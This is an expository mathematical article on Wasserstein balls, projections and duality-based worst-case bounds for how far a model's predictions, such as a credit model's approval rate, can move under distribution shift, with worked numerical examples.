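# Wasserstein projections and bounds on how far a model's predictions move under distribution shift

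## Distribution shift, the Wasserstein distance and what is projected onto what

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a statistical model is tested on and the data it is later used on. Suppose a bank tests a credit model on last year's loan applicants. Interest rates then rise, and this year's applicants owe more relative to their income. The model is the same, but the applicants have changed, and the bank wants to know how far the model's approval rate can move.

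The question has no useful answer without a limit on how different the new applicants may be. The Wasserstein distance, which measures the least effort needed to turn one population into another, can set that limit. An analyst can find the population closest to last year's in which the average debt-to-income ratio is ten points higher, then run the model on it. Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, suggest a stress test of this kind for credit models. The analyst can also look for the lowest approval rate among all populations within a fixed distance of last year's. That minimum is a lower bound on the approval rate for every population within that distance, whereas the stress test shows only one possible outcome.

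### Moving one population onto another

The reference distribution, written $P$, is the population from which the shift is measured. For a trained model, it is usually the test sample with equal weight on each point, so each of $n$ applicants has weight $1/n$. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* that engineers who simulate physical systems more often specify a density for $P$, based on measurements and expert judgement.

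Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between inputs and true labels stays the same. The bank's case is covariate shift if applicants with a given income, debt and history are exactly as likely to repay as applicants with the same values were last year. This may well be false in a recession.

Measuring a shift first requires a distance between two inputs, $d(x,y)$, called the ground metric. If the only feature is debt-to-income ratio, this can be the difference in percentage points. With several features, someone has to decide how many percentage points of debt-to-income ratio count as much as one year of age, and the meaning of every later number depends on that decision.

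Next comes the coupling, a plan $\pi$ stating how much probability moves from each input to each other input. The books must balance: what leaves an input adds up to its weight under $P$, and what arrives adds up to its weight under the new distribution $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest such plan. For finite sets of points, Auricchio, Loli and Veneroni (2025), in *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance*, write it as

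$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,y} d(x,y)^p\,\pi(x,y)\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p=1$ gives $W_1$, the average distance moved. Setting $p=2$ gives $W_2$, the root of the average squared distance.

Suppose two applicants, each with weight one half, have debt-to-income ratios of 20 and 40 per cent, and the ratios in the new population are 20 and 60. One coupling keeps the first applicant at 20 and moves the second from 40 to 60, an average move of $\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 20=10$ points. The other moves 20 to 60 and 40 to 20, an average of 30 points. Any mixture of the two falls in between, so $W_1=10$. The first coupling also minimises the average squared move, which is $\tfrac12\cdot 400=200$, so $W_2=\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1$.

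If the new population instead has ratios of 30 and 50, everyone moves 10 points, and both $W_1$ and $W_2$ equal 10. This population and the previous one have the same average ratio, 40, and the same $W_1$. $W_2$ is larger for the previous one because it squares the distances, and one move of 20 gives 400 while two moves of 10 give a total of 200.

With a single feature the cheapest coupling always pairs the lowest value with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on up. The distance then depends only on the two quantile functions, where a quantile function gives, for each fraction, the value below which that fraction of the data lies. This makes one-feature problems very easy to compute. (A separate literature treats a single image as a distribution of pixel mass and measures how far that mass moves across the picture, as Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, do; that is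 a different problem.)

### What the ball contains

A Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ is the set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance $r$ of the reference distribution $P$. When the radius is zero, the ball contains only $P$. When it is positive, the ball contains both discrete and continuous distributions, including some with scenarios absent from the data, as *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes in a study of asset and liability management.

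Those unseen scenarios are the main reason to prefer a Wasserstein ball to one built on relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Relative entropy measures how heavily one has to reweight $P$ to obtain $Q$, and it is infinite if $Q$ puts weight where $P$ has none. A relative-entropy ball around a test sample therefore contains only reweighted versions of that sample. If nobody in the bank's sample owes more than 60 per cent of income, no reweighting will produce such a person. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) raised this objection to their own method in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*. They did not think it serious in practice, because adding distributions whose expectations are close to those in the ball hardly changes the risk figure. The objection looks more serious when the sample is small and the shift goes beyond its range.

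A distribution in a Wasserstein ball can include invented people, and closeness in the ground metric does not make their combinations of features plausible. For example, it may include a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history if that point is close enough to one in the original data. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore also require the perturbed data to preserve the original dependence between features.

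The approval rate depends only on predictions, so it can be computed without knowing whether the invented applicants would repay. Accuracy also requires true labels, and Monteiro and Loubes note that they cannot compute it on their shifted data. Work on image classifiers avoids this problem by treating examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so that each image keeps its label when it moves. This is safe when an image's pixels change by a few shades, but it is a strong assumption for an applicant whose debts have doubled. It also differs from covariate shift, under which the applicant's chance of repayment would be that of people with the new level of debt.

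### An average budget against a limit on every point

The radius $r$ limits an average over all points, so a few points can move much farther than $r$. Under $W_2$, the average squared distance moved can be at most $r^2$. One per cent of the points can therefore move $10r$ each if the rest stay put, because $0.01\times(10r)^2=r^2$. Under $W_1$, the same one per cent can move $100r$ each. In general, under $W_p$, a share $\alpha$ of the points can move $r/\alpha^{1/p}$ each.

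In the bank example, a $W_2$ ball of radius 2 points around 10,000 applicants allows some people's ratios to change by much more than 2 points. It contains a population in which 100 people's ratios have risen by 20 points, and another in which a single person's ratio has risen by 200 points.

The distance that matches that stricter rule is $W_\infty$, the length of the longest single move in a coupling, using the coupling that makes this length as small as possible. According to *Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems* (2020), the worst distribution in a $W_\infty$ ball around $N$ data points also sits on $N$ points, each at most the radius away from a data point. Most research on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail) uses this rule, limiting how much each image may change.

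Applying a decision rule to the two applicants shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a ratio of 45 or more. On the reference distribution, where the ratios are 20 and 40, it approves both applicants. We then look for the lowest approval rate in a ball of radius 10.

A $W_2$ radius of 10 allows $10^2=100$ units of squared distance, weighted by the share of the total weight that moves. The applicant at 40 needs to move only 5 points to cross the refusal threshold, so moving that half of the weight uses $\tfrac12\cdot 25=12.5$ units. The other applicant needs to move 25 points, which uses 625 units for each unit of weight, so the remaining 87.5 units are enough to move 0.14 of the total weight. (A coupling may split a point's weight; in a large sample this would mean that 28 per cent of the low-debt applicants move and the others stay.) Refusals rise to 64 per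 cent, and approvals fall to 36 per cent.

| Distance that sets the ball, radius 10 | A worst population in the ball | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 20% of the weight at ratio 20, 80% at 45 | 20% |
| $W_2$ | 36% of the weight at ratio 20, 64% at 45 | 36% |
| $W_\infty$ | 50% of the weight at ratio 20, 50% at 45 | 50% |

The Wasserstein distances satisfy $W_1 \le W_2 \le W_\infty$, so for the same center and radius, the $W_1$ ball contains the $W_2$ ball, which contains the $W_\infty$ ball.

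Using the budget first on the points that have the least distance to move is the rule for solving a fractional knapsack, the textbook problem of filling a bag with the most valuable goods when the goods can be divided. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) credits Ho-Nguyen and Wright with showing that the worst-case error rate on a finite sample reduces to this problem, once the distance from each point to the nearest input that the model gets wrong is known. Those distances are trivial to compute for a cutoff on one feature but can be hard to compute exactly for a neural network, which accounts for most of the subject's difficulty.

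The difference between an average budget and a limit on every point also matters for real classifiers. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain that the average budget is the stronger threat because an attacker can slightly change the images close to the decision boundary and save the rest of the budget for images farther away. In a follow-up, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) took image classifiers that were already robust to a fixed limit on every image and briefly trained them further against the average budget. The networks became more robust to the average budget and kept their robustness to the fixed limit. The gains were smaller for networks first trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

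### Three operations

People use "projection" for two different computations in this field, and a third computation, the worst case, often appears alongside them. The example of the two applicants can illustrate all three.

**Projecting the reference distribution onto a condition.** This kind of projection starts with a set of distributions that meet a condition, such as "average ratio equal to 40", and finds the member nearest to $P$. Auricchio and colleagues define a projection of $P$ onto a set $K$ as a member of $K$ that is no farther from $P$ than any other member. The computation gives the distance, so no radius is chosen beforehand.

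For the two applicants under $W_2$, the nearest population with the required average has ratios 30 and 50, and the model approves half of it. To raise the average by 10 points, the ratios must move by at least 10 on average. The root mean square of the moves is therefore also at least 10, and it equals 10 only when every ratio rises by exactly 10. Applying one map to every input, as here, gives a push-forward of $P$. The theorem behind the computation also covers many other conditions.

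Under $W_1$ the nearest population is not unique, since ratios of 20 and 60 are exactly as near as 30 and 50. Ties can occur for every $p$ when inputs can take only certain values. In an example from Auricchio and colleagues, all the weight starts on the middle one of three points in a row, and no point is allowed to hold more than half. Half the weight must therefore move, and the distance is the same whether it goes left, right or some each way.

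**Projecting an outside distribution back into the ball.** Search algorithms use this projection as a repair step. Bai and colleagues look for harmful shifts by moving each image slightly in the direction that raises the model's loss, then projecting the data back if they have left the ball. Suppose a step has produced the ratios 20 and 60, at $W_2$ distance 14.1 from $P$, and the radius is 10. Moving each point only $10/14.1$ of the way from its original position gives ratios of 20 and about 54.1. This population is at distance 10 from $P$ and about 4.1 from the outside one. By the triangle inequality, no population in the ball is closer to the outside one.

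Under $W_\infty$, each point can be projected separately by shortening any move that is too long. Under $W_2$, how far one point may move depends on how far all the others move. This complicates training a network on small batches. To work around it, Bai and colleagues (2025) estimated the overall sensitivity of the loss from a random tenth of the training set, then gave each batch its own share of the perturbation budget.

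**Finding the worst case inside the ball.** The worst-case expectation is the largest average of a model's output or loss over all distributions in the ball:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[f(X)].$$

Taking $f$ to be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval gives the 64 per cent of refusals found above.

The worst population and the projected one both lie at $W_2$ distance 10 from the reference distribution. The projected population has an average ratio of 40 and an approval rate of 50 per cent, while the worst population has an average ratio of 36 and an approval rate of 36 per cent. Average debt rises less in the worst population, but approvals fall further because the shift moves only applicants near the cutoff. An analyst who considered only the projected population and reported that approvals fall to 50 per cent under a shift of this size would have understated the worst-case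 fall by 14 points.

Projecting onto a condition yields a scenario, and projecting back into the ball yields another candidate distribution, which is an adversarial scenario. Only the worst case yields a bound, and only if someone has solved the problem exactly or proved a limit on the solution. A search that stops early shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. Le and colleagues state that the value their attack finds is a lower bound on the true worst-case risk. A certificate is a computed number proved to be no smaller than the worst-case risk or, for accuracy, no larger than the worst-case accuracy. Certificates usually come from duality, which turns the search over distributions into a simpler minimisation, or from the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's value per unit of change in its input.

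The literature blurs this distinction. In their introduction, Monteiro and Loubes describe their shifted data sets as the worst-case or most influential distributions within an allowed radius. But in their theorem and experiments, they compute the nearest distribution whose features have a chosen average. This is a sound way to generate scenarios, but it does not bound the effect of other shifts of the same size.

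### Where the method came from

Financial supervisors ran stress tests long before they had a distance between distributions to use in them. They chose a shock and ran it through a model of a portfolio or a banking system. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) describes a persistent difficulty, which is that a useful scenario has to be both severe and plausible, and a handpicked one can easily fail to be both. In 2009 Breuer and colleagues proposed searching for severe scenarios within a neighbourhood of the baseline model. Reverse stress tests start from a stated bad outcome and look for the most likely way to reach it, which resembles a projection onto a condition. Breuer and Csiszár then used the neighbourhood idea to define a single figure, the distribution model risk of a portfolio, as its maximum expected loss over a ball of plausible distributions.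 The ball is measured by relative entropy or a related divergence, and the user sets its radius by hand.

Operations researchers had arrived at the same approach by studying decisions. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace that field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions, some of them implausible, can share a mean and variance, so in the 2010s researchers turned to balls of distributions around the observed data. Wasserstein balls for general continuous quantities followed, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) is among the main references. *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance* (2018) recovered the worst case under relative entropy, the older measure, as a limit of its own Wasserstein formula.

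Projection onto a condition has more varied origins. *Constrained deepest descent in the 2-Wasserstein metric*, a mathematical paper from 2003, contains an early instance, in which shifting and stretching a density gives the nearest density with a given mean and variance. Engineers used sensitivity analysis to study which inputs drive a simulation's output and what happens if the assumed inputs are wrong. Il Idrissi and colleagues, several of them at the French utility EDF, observe that many of these studies solve the same problem, finding the distribution nearest to $P$ in a class that meets some condition. In one of their examples, a model predicts the water level of a river beside an industrial site. One input is a roughness coefficient for the riverbed, assumed to lie between 20 and 50, and the engineers want to know how the prediction behaves if the true range is 5 to 65. In another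 example, the median wage in an economic model falls from $2,000 to $1,800.

*Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability* (Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) brought this approach to machine learning, using relative-entropy projections of the test inputs to explain the predictions of black-box models. These projections again reweight the data points already in the sample. Il Idrissi and colleagues replaced relative entropy with $W_2$, so that the projection moves the data points, and Monteiro and Loubes did the same for conditions on averages, such as the mean age in a table of incomes or the mean brightness of a set of photographs. Jean-Michel Loubes co-wrote all three papers.

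## What is proved about the worst case inside a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can find the worst one by checking each in turn. Kuhn and colleagues call the search "nature's subproblem", imagining that nature picks the most harmful distribution in the ball after the analyst has chosen a model. Much of the theory consists of ways to replace the unknown distribution with a smaller unknown, in the best case a single number.

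### A bound from the cheapest coupling

The simplest result needs only the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant $x$ a score $f(x)$, and the score never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance:

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,d(x,y)\quad\text{for all }x,y.$$

Let $Q$ be any distribution in a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ around $P$, and let $\pi$ be the cheapest coupling between the two. The weight leaving each input matches $P$ and the weight arriving matches $Q$, so the difference between the average scores is an average over the moves:

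$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]=\sum_{x,y}\pi(x,y)\,\big(f(y)-f(x)\big).$$

Each bracket is at most $L\,d(x,y)$ in size, and therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\big|\le L\sum_{x,y}\pi(x,y)\,d(x,y)=L\,W_1(P,Q)\le L\,r.$$

If a score between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.02 per percentage point of debt-to-income ratio, a shift of 3 points in $W_1$ distance moves the average score by at most 0.06. This bound holds for any reference distribution. It also holds for $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ balls of the same radius, because the $W_1$ ball contains them.

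Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, derive the same bound from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. By this theorem, $W_1(P,Q)$ is the largest possible difference between a function's averages under $P$ and $Q$ when the function has Lipschitz constant 1. So an analyst who knows only the model's Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot improve on the bound.

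For a particular model, though, it can be very loose, since $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere, including places with no data. Suppose the score falls by 0.02 per point between ratios of 44 and 46 and is flat everywhere else. The total fall is 0.04, and no shift of any size can move the average by more than that. At a radius of 10 points the Lipschitz bound is 0.2. (For a neural network $L$ is itself hard to compute, so certificates use an upper estimate of it.)

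These bounds are less useful for decisions than for scores. An approve-or-refuse rule jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff, however small the change in input, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Gao and Kleywegt allow for jumps: if $|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,d(x,y)^p+M$, the average of $f$ changes by at most $L\,r^p+M$ over a $W_p$ ball of radius $r$. But for a yes/no decision $M$ must be at least 1, which makes the bound uninformative because a share can never change by more than 1.

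### Strong duality

An exact formula exists, and it also covers decisions. For any positive radius,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r^p+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{y}\big(f(y)-\lambda\,d(X,y)^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The left side is the search over all distributions in the ball. The right side has one unknown number, $\lambda$, and a separate search at each data point.

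The multiplier $\lambda$ can be read as a penalty on movement. Moving a unit of weight from $x$ to $y$ gives a net result of $f(y) - \lambda\,d(x,y)^p$. The inner supremum is the best net result for weight that starts at $x$, and it is at least $f(x)$ because the weight can stay where it is. The expectation averages these results over the reference distribution, which for a test sample is the mean of $n$ numbers. The remaining term, $\lambda r^p$, is the penalty on the total allowed transport, $r^p$. Raising $\lambda$ makes weight move less and lowers the expectation, but it also raises $\lambda r^p$, and the minimum lies where these two effects balance.

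$P$ is the only distribution on the right-hand side. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, regard this as the main practical benefit, because the analyst usually chose $P$ to be easy to compute with or sample from.

Half of the theorem takes three lines. Write $\varphi_\lambda(x)$ for the inner supremum. By its definition,

$$f(y)\le \varphi_\lambda(x)+\lambda\,d(x,y)^p\quad\text{for all }x,y.$$

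Now average both sides over a coupling of $P$ and $Q$ that costs at most $r^p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\le \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]+\lambda r^p.$$

This inequality, weak duality, holds for every $Q$ in the ball and every $\lambda\ge 0$, so any such $\lambda$ gives a valid certificate, though a poor choice gives a loose one. The certificate is valid only if the inner supremum is computed exactly or overestimated. If the search stops at a local maximum and misses a better $y$, the computed $\varphi_\lambda$ is too small and the total may fall below the true worst case.

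Setting $p=1$ and $\lambda=L$ gives the Lipschitz bound. Moving a point then raises $f$ by no more than the transport penalty, so leaving every point in place is optimal. Hence $\varphi_L=f$, and the right side becomes $\mathbb{E}_P[f]+Lr$.

Strong duality, the harder half to prove, means that the best $\lambda$ leaves no gap between the dual bound and the worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved this in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) for $W_1$ balls around a sample, under conditions on the form of $f$. Blanchet and Murthy extended it to general reference distributions, as did Gao and Kleywegt in a paper posted days later. Gao and Kleywegt's proof is constructive and uses the best $\lambda$ to build distributions inside the ball whose averages approach the dual value.

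Blanchet and Murthy objected that this proof seems to assume a property that fails in spaces of random paths. The property holds for a model with finitely many numerical features, so the objection applies to insurance reserves that evolve over time but not to the bank's table of applicants.

Both papers assume that $f$ is upper semicontinuous, which for a yes/no rule means that an input exactly on the boundary counts as a bad outcome. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (Fan, Park and Xu, 2023) restates a later theorem by Zhang and co-authors that drops this assumption and also allows infinite transport costs, such as those that keep each image's label fixed. If the analyst wants separate budgets for, say, debt and age, the dual has one multiplier per budget, as *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (Ichiba and Shi,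 2026) proves.

When a worst distribution exists, it moves all the weight at $x$ to inputs $y$ that maximise $f(y)-\lambda^*d(x,y)^p$, where $\lambda^*$ is the best multiplier. If $\lambda^*$ is positive, the worst distribution uses the whole budget. If $\lambda^*$ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the weight to where $f$ is highest.

For a sample of $n$ points, Gao and Kleywegt show that some worst-case distribution is supported on at most $n+1$ points. All the mass at each data point moves to a single destination, except that one point's mass may split between two. This is because, once the possible destinations are known, choosing how much weight to send to each is a linear program with a single budget constraint, and such a program has a solution with at most one fractional entry.

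### A linear model

For a linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the dual takes a few lines of algebra. Use $W_2$ with ordinary Euclidean distance. At price $\lambda$, the best destination for a point at $x$ maximises $w\cdot y-\lambda\|y-x\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $y=x+w/(2\lambda)$, and the net gain over staying put is $\|w\|^2/(4\lambda)$, the same for every point. What remains is to minimise

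$$\lambda r^2+\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\lambda}$$

over $\lambda$. The minimum is at $\lambda^*=\|w\|/(2r)$, where the expression equals $r\|w\|$. So

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[w\cdot X+b]=\mathbb{E}_P[w\cdot X+b]+r\|w\|.$$

Substituting $\lambda^*$ into the formula for $y$ shows that every point moves by exactly $r$ in the direction of $w$, so the worst distribution is the original one translated by that amount.

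If two standardised features have weights 0.3 and $-0.4$, then $\|w\|=0.5$, and at a radius of 0.2 the average output can rise by at most $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. Adding 0.12 to every applicant's first feature and subtracting 0.16 from the second achieves this maximum, since $0.3\times0.12+0.4\times0.16=0.1$.

For a linear model, the Lipschitz constant is $\|w\|$ everywhere, so the Lipschitz bound is exact. The choice between $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ makes no difference, unlike with the earlier cutoff rule, because shifting every point by the same vector of length $r$ moves the distribution a distance $r$ in all three.

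The bound still depends heavily on the ground metric. Gao and Kleywegt give the general rule for linear functions, in which the dual norm of the weights replaces the Euclidean norm. If the distance between two applicants is the larger of their two feature differences, both features can move by the full 0.2 and the average can rise by $0.2\times(0.3+0.4)=0.14$. If the distance is the sum of the differences, the worst-case shift moves only the second feature and the average rises by $0.2\times0.4=0.08$, a little over half as much for the same model and radius.

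The formula assumes that features can move freely. If some cannot (a count of past defaults can't fall below zero, for example), $r\|w\|$ is still an upper bound, but the true worst case may be smaller. Logistic regression is linear in its log-odds but not in its predicted probability, so the formula applies directly only to the log-odds.

Squared error has an exact formula too. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, use a result of Blanchet and co-authors for linear regression in which inputs may move but the true values attached to them may not. Over a $W_2$ ball, the largest mean squared error is

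$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error on }P}+r\|w\|\Big)^2.$$

Moving the inputs changes the residuals by an amount whose root mean square is at most $r\|w\|$, so the upper bound follows from the triangle inequality for root-mean-square values. The worst shift moves each point in proportion to its residual, so the points with the largest errors move farthest. With a mean squared error of 4, the weights above and a radius of 0.2, the worst-case mean squared error is $(2+0.1)^2=4.41$.

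### A yes/no decision

For a decision, the inner search of the dual becomes a question of distance. Let $f$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. An approved applicant at distance $d_i$ from the nearest refused input either stays put, with a net result of 0, or moves just far enough for a refusal, with a net result of $1-\lambda d_i^p$. Blanchet and Murthy's formula for the worst-case share of refusals follows directly:

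$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\,1-\lambda d_i^p\big)\Big\}.$$

Applicants whom the model already refuses have $d_i=0$ and contribute 1 each.

Suppose the model approves ten applicants of equal weight, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 from the boundary. The $W_2$ radius is 0.2, so the budget is $0.2^2=0.04$. As with the two applicants earlier, the nearest flip first. Moving all of an applicant's weight to the boundary uses one tenth of the squared distance, or 0.001, 0.004, 0.009 and 0.025 for the nearest four. That totals 0.039 and leaves 0.001 for an applicant at distance 1. At that distance, each unit of weight uses one unit of budget, so another 0.001 of the total weight flips. The flipped share is $0.4+0.001$, or 40.1 per cent.

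The dual confirms that no cleverer plan exists. Each row below shows a valid upper bound, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Price of the budget, $0.04\lambda$ | Average net result per applicant | Upper bound on flipped share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.4805 | 50.05% |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.361 | 40.1% |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.322 | 40.2% |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.244 | 40.4% |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 56.0% |

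The plan that flips the nearest applicants gives a lower bound of 40.1 per cent, and the row for $\lambda=1$ gives an upper bound of the same value, so the worst case is 40.1 per cent. This proof doesn't need strong duality. The upper bound barely changes between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=4$, so a rough guess at the multiplier would have given nearly the same result.

The split applicant is an artefact of letting weight divide. Two applicants are tied at distance 1, and the worst case is the same whether one per cent of one of them moves, as in Gao and Kleywegt's construction, or half a per cent of each, as in Blanchet and Murthy's. In an actual group of ten people, four would flip. Gao and Kleywegt show more generally that if each data point consists of $K$ equal pieces that must move whole, the shortfall from the true worst case shrinks at least as fast as $1/(nK)$, under mild conditions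 on $f$.

The worst case does not grow in proportion to the radius. Halving the radius from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves a budget of 0.01, enough to flip 25.6 per cent. Doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the share to only 52.1 per cent, because the extra budget has to move applicants who are a full unit from the boundary. The worst case depends on how many points lie close to the boundary, which the average output on the test sample does not measure.

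When the reference distribution is a smooth density, no point needs to split. Blanchet and Murthy's result then implies that the worst-case share of refusals equals the share of the *original* population within a certain distance of refusal. To find this distance, the analyst widens a band around the refusal region until moving everyone in the band into that region would use the whole budget.

Suppose debt-to-income ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and the model refuses anyone at 45 or above, which is 10 per cent of applicants. A $W_1$ radius of 1 point allows ratios to shift by an average of 1 point across all applicants. That is just enough to move everyone between 35 and 45 up to 45, because they are a fifth of applicants and move an average of 5 points each, and $0.2\times5=1$. The worst-case refusal rate is therefore the share of applicants whose original ratios are above 35,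 which is 30 per cent, three times the original refusal rate.

Duality does nothing to ease the search for the nearest refused input, which remains the hard part for a neural network.

### When the worst case is infinite or out of reach

Duality gives no finite bound if the output can grow faster than the transport cost. If we measure the ball in $W_1$ for the regression above, with the same weights and radius of 0.2, a share $\varepsilon$ of the points can move a distance of $0.2/\varepsilon$ each. Their squared errors grow with the square of that distance, so the mean squared error rises by about $0.01/\varepsilon$. Moving one point in a hundred adds about 1, and moving one in a million adds about 10,000. The increase has no limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the worst case is infinite, whereas it was 4.41 under $W_2$.

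Gao and Kleywegt prove the general statement. If the ratio of $f(y)$ to $d(x,y)^p$ is unbounded as $y$ goes to infinity, the worst case is infinite for every positive radius. The dual value is then also infinite for every $\lambda$. They advise choosing $p$ large enough to keep this ratio bounded. Blanchet and Murthy similarly conclude that the behaviour of $f$ should guide the choice of transport cost.

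The problem cannot arise for approval rates, error rates or probabilities, which never exceed 1, or for inputs confined to a bounded region. In these cases the bound is always finite, but it can be uninformative. In the ten-point example the mean squared distance to the boundary is 2.839, so at any radius above about 1.69 the budget can flip every prediction. The multiplier is then zero and the worst case is 100 per cent, which is the maximum for any rate.

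Sometimes the worst case is finite but no distribution reaches it. Gao and Kleywegt give an example with a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ around a reference distribution that puts all its weight at 0. The output is zero up to some positive threshold $a$ and then rises with slope 1. Moving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the weight to $r/\varepsilon$ gives an average output of $r-\varepsilon a$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this average approaches $r$ but never reaches it.

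The bound $r$ is correct, but the distributions that come close to it don't describe plausible populations, because they put a vanishing share of people at absurdly large values. An analyst who sees a high worst case should check where the probability mass moved before treating it as a forecast.

### Small radii

For a complicated model, the search at each data point can be out of reach. If the radius is small, gradients give a cheap estimate. Bartl and colleagues prove that under $W_2$

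$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[f]=\mathbb{E}_P[f]+r\,G+o(r),\qquad G=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\|\nabla f(X)\|^2\big]}.$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, $G$ is its root-mean-square size over the reference distribution, and $o(r)$ is a remainder that shrinks faster than $r$. For other values of $p$ above 1, the exponent 2 in $G$ becomes $q=p/(p-1)$ and the square root becomes a $q$-th root. The theorem requires the gradient to be continuous and not grow too fast. Bartl and colleagues state it for problems in which the decision-maker also adjusts the model, and a fixed model is the simple case.

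The proof establishes an upper bound and a matching lower bound. When a point moves from $x$ to $y$, the change in $f$ is the gradient along the line between them, multiplied by the displacement. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of this product is at most the root-mean-square gradient times the root-mean-square displacement, which is at most $r$. As $r$ shrinks, the gradient along the line approaches the gradient at the starting point, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from a shift that moves each point $x$ by $r\,\nabla f(x)/G$, so the distance a point moves is proportional to how steep $f$ is there.

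Suppose the bank's score has a slope of 0.01 per point for half of the applicants and 0.07 for the other half, and its steepest slope anywhere is 0.08. The root mean square of 0.01 and 0.07 is 0.05. At a radius of 2 points, the estimated change in the average score is 0.10, and the Lipschitz bound is 0.16. The corresponding shift for the estimate moves applicants on the gentle slope by 0.4 points and those on the steep slope by 2.8 points.

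Bartl and colleagues propose $G$ as a measure of a neural network's robustness because it does not depend on the network's architecture or the attack method. Computing it takes one gradient per data point.

They also compare it with Lam's matching result for relative entropy, whose leading term depends on the variance of $f$ rather than its gradient. A relative-entropy ball allows the sample to be reweighted, which changes the average only if the outputs differ from point to point. A Wasserstein ball allows the points to move, which changes the average only if the output is sloped. If the reference distribution puts all its weight on one input, there is nothing to reweight, and the Wasserstein formula gives the slope at that input.

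Extra conditions on the shift can also change the formula. In an example from option pricing, Bartl and colleagues require every distribution in the ball to keep the same mean. The standard deviation of the gradient then replaces its root mean square, because the average gradient contributes only when the mean moves, which the condition forbids.

The theorem describes what happens as $r$ goes to zero. It doesn't limit the remainder at any particular radius, so it doesn't bound the worst case there. In the squared-error example, the gradient has a root mean square of 2, so the estimate at radius 0.2 is $4+0.4=4.40$. The true worst case is 4.41, slightly above the estimate, so the estimate can't serve as a certificate.

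The gap between the estimate and the true worst case can also be large. If we replace the sharp cutoff in the ten-applicant example with a smooth ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over the last 0.01 before the boundary, the gradient is zero at all ten applicants. The estimate is then no change at any radius, while the true worst case at radius 0.2 is still at least 40.1 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem, because for very small radii the flipped share grows with $r^2$, which falls below any positive multiple of $r$ as $r$ shrinks. Much the same happens with a classifier whose outputs are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a low value of $G$ is weak evidence that such a model is robust.

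An analyst can turn the estimate into a bound by adding a limit on curvature. Suppose the slope of $f$ along any straight line never rises by more than $M$ per unit of distance. Then

$$f(y)\le f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot(y-x)+\tfrac{M}{2}\|y-x\|^2,$$

and averaging over a coupling shows that the worst case under $W_2$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_P[f]+rG+\tfrac{M}{2}r^2$ for every radius. For the squared error $M=2\|w\|^2=0.5$, the extra term is 0.01, and the bound is exactly 4.41. For the smooth ramp $M$ is huge and the bound is correct but useless. Networks built from piecewise linear units have slopes that jump, so in general they have no finite $M$ at all.

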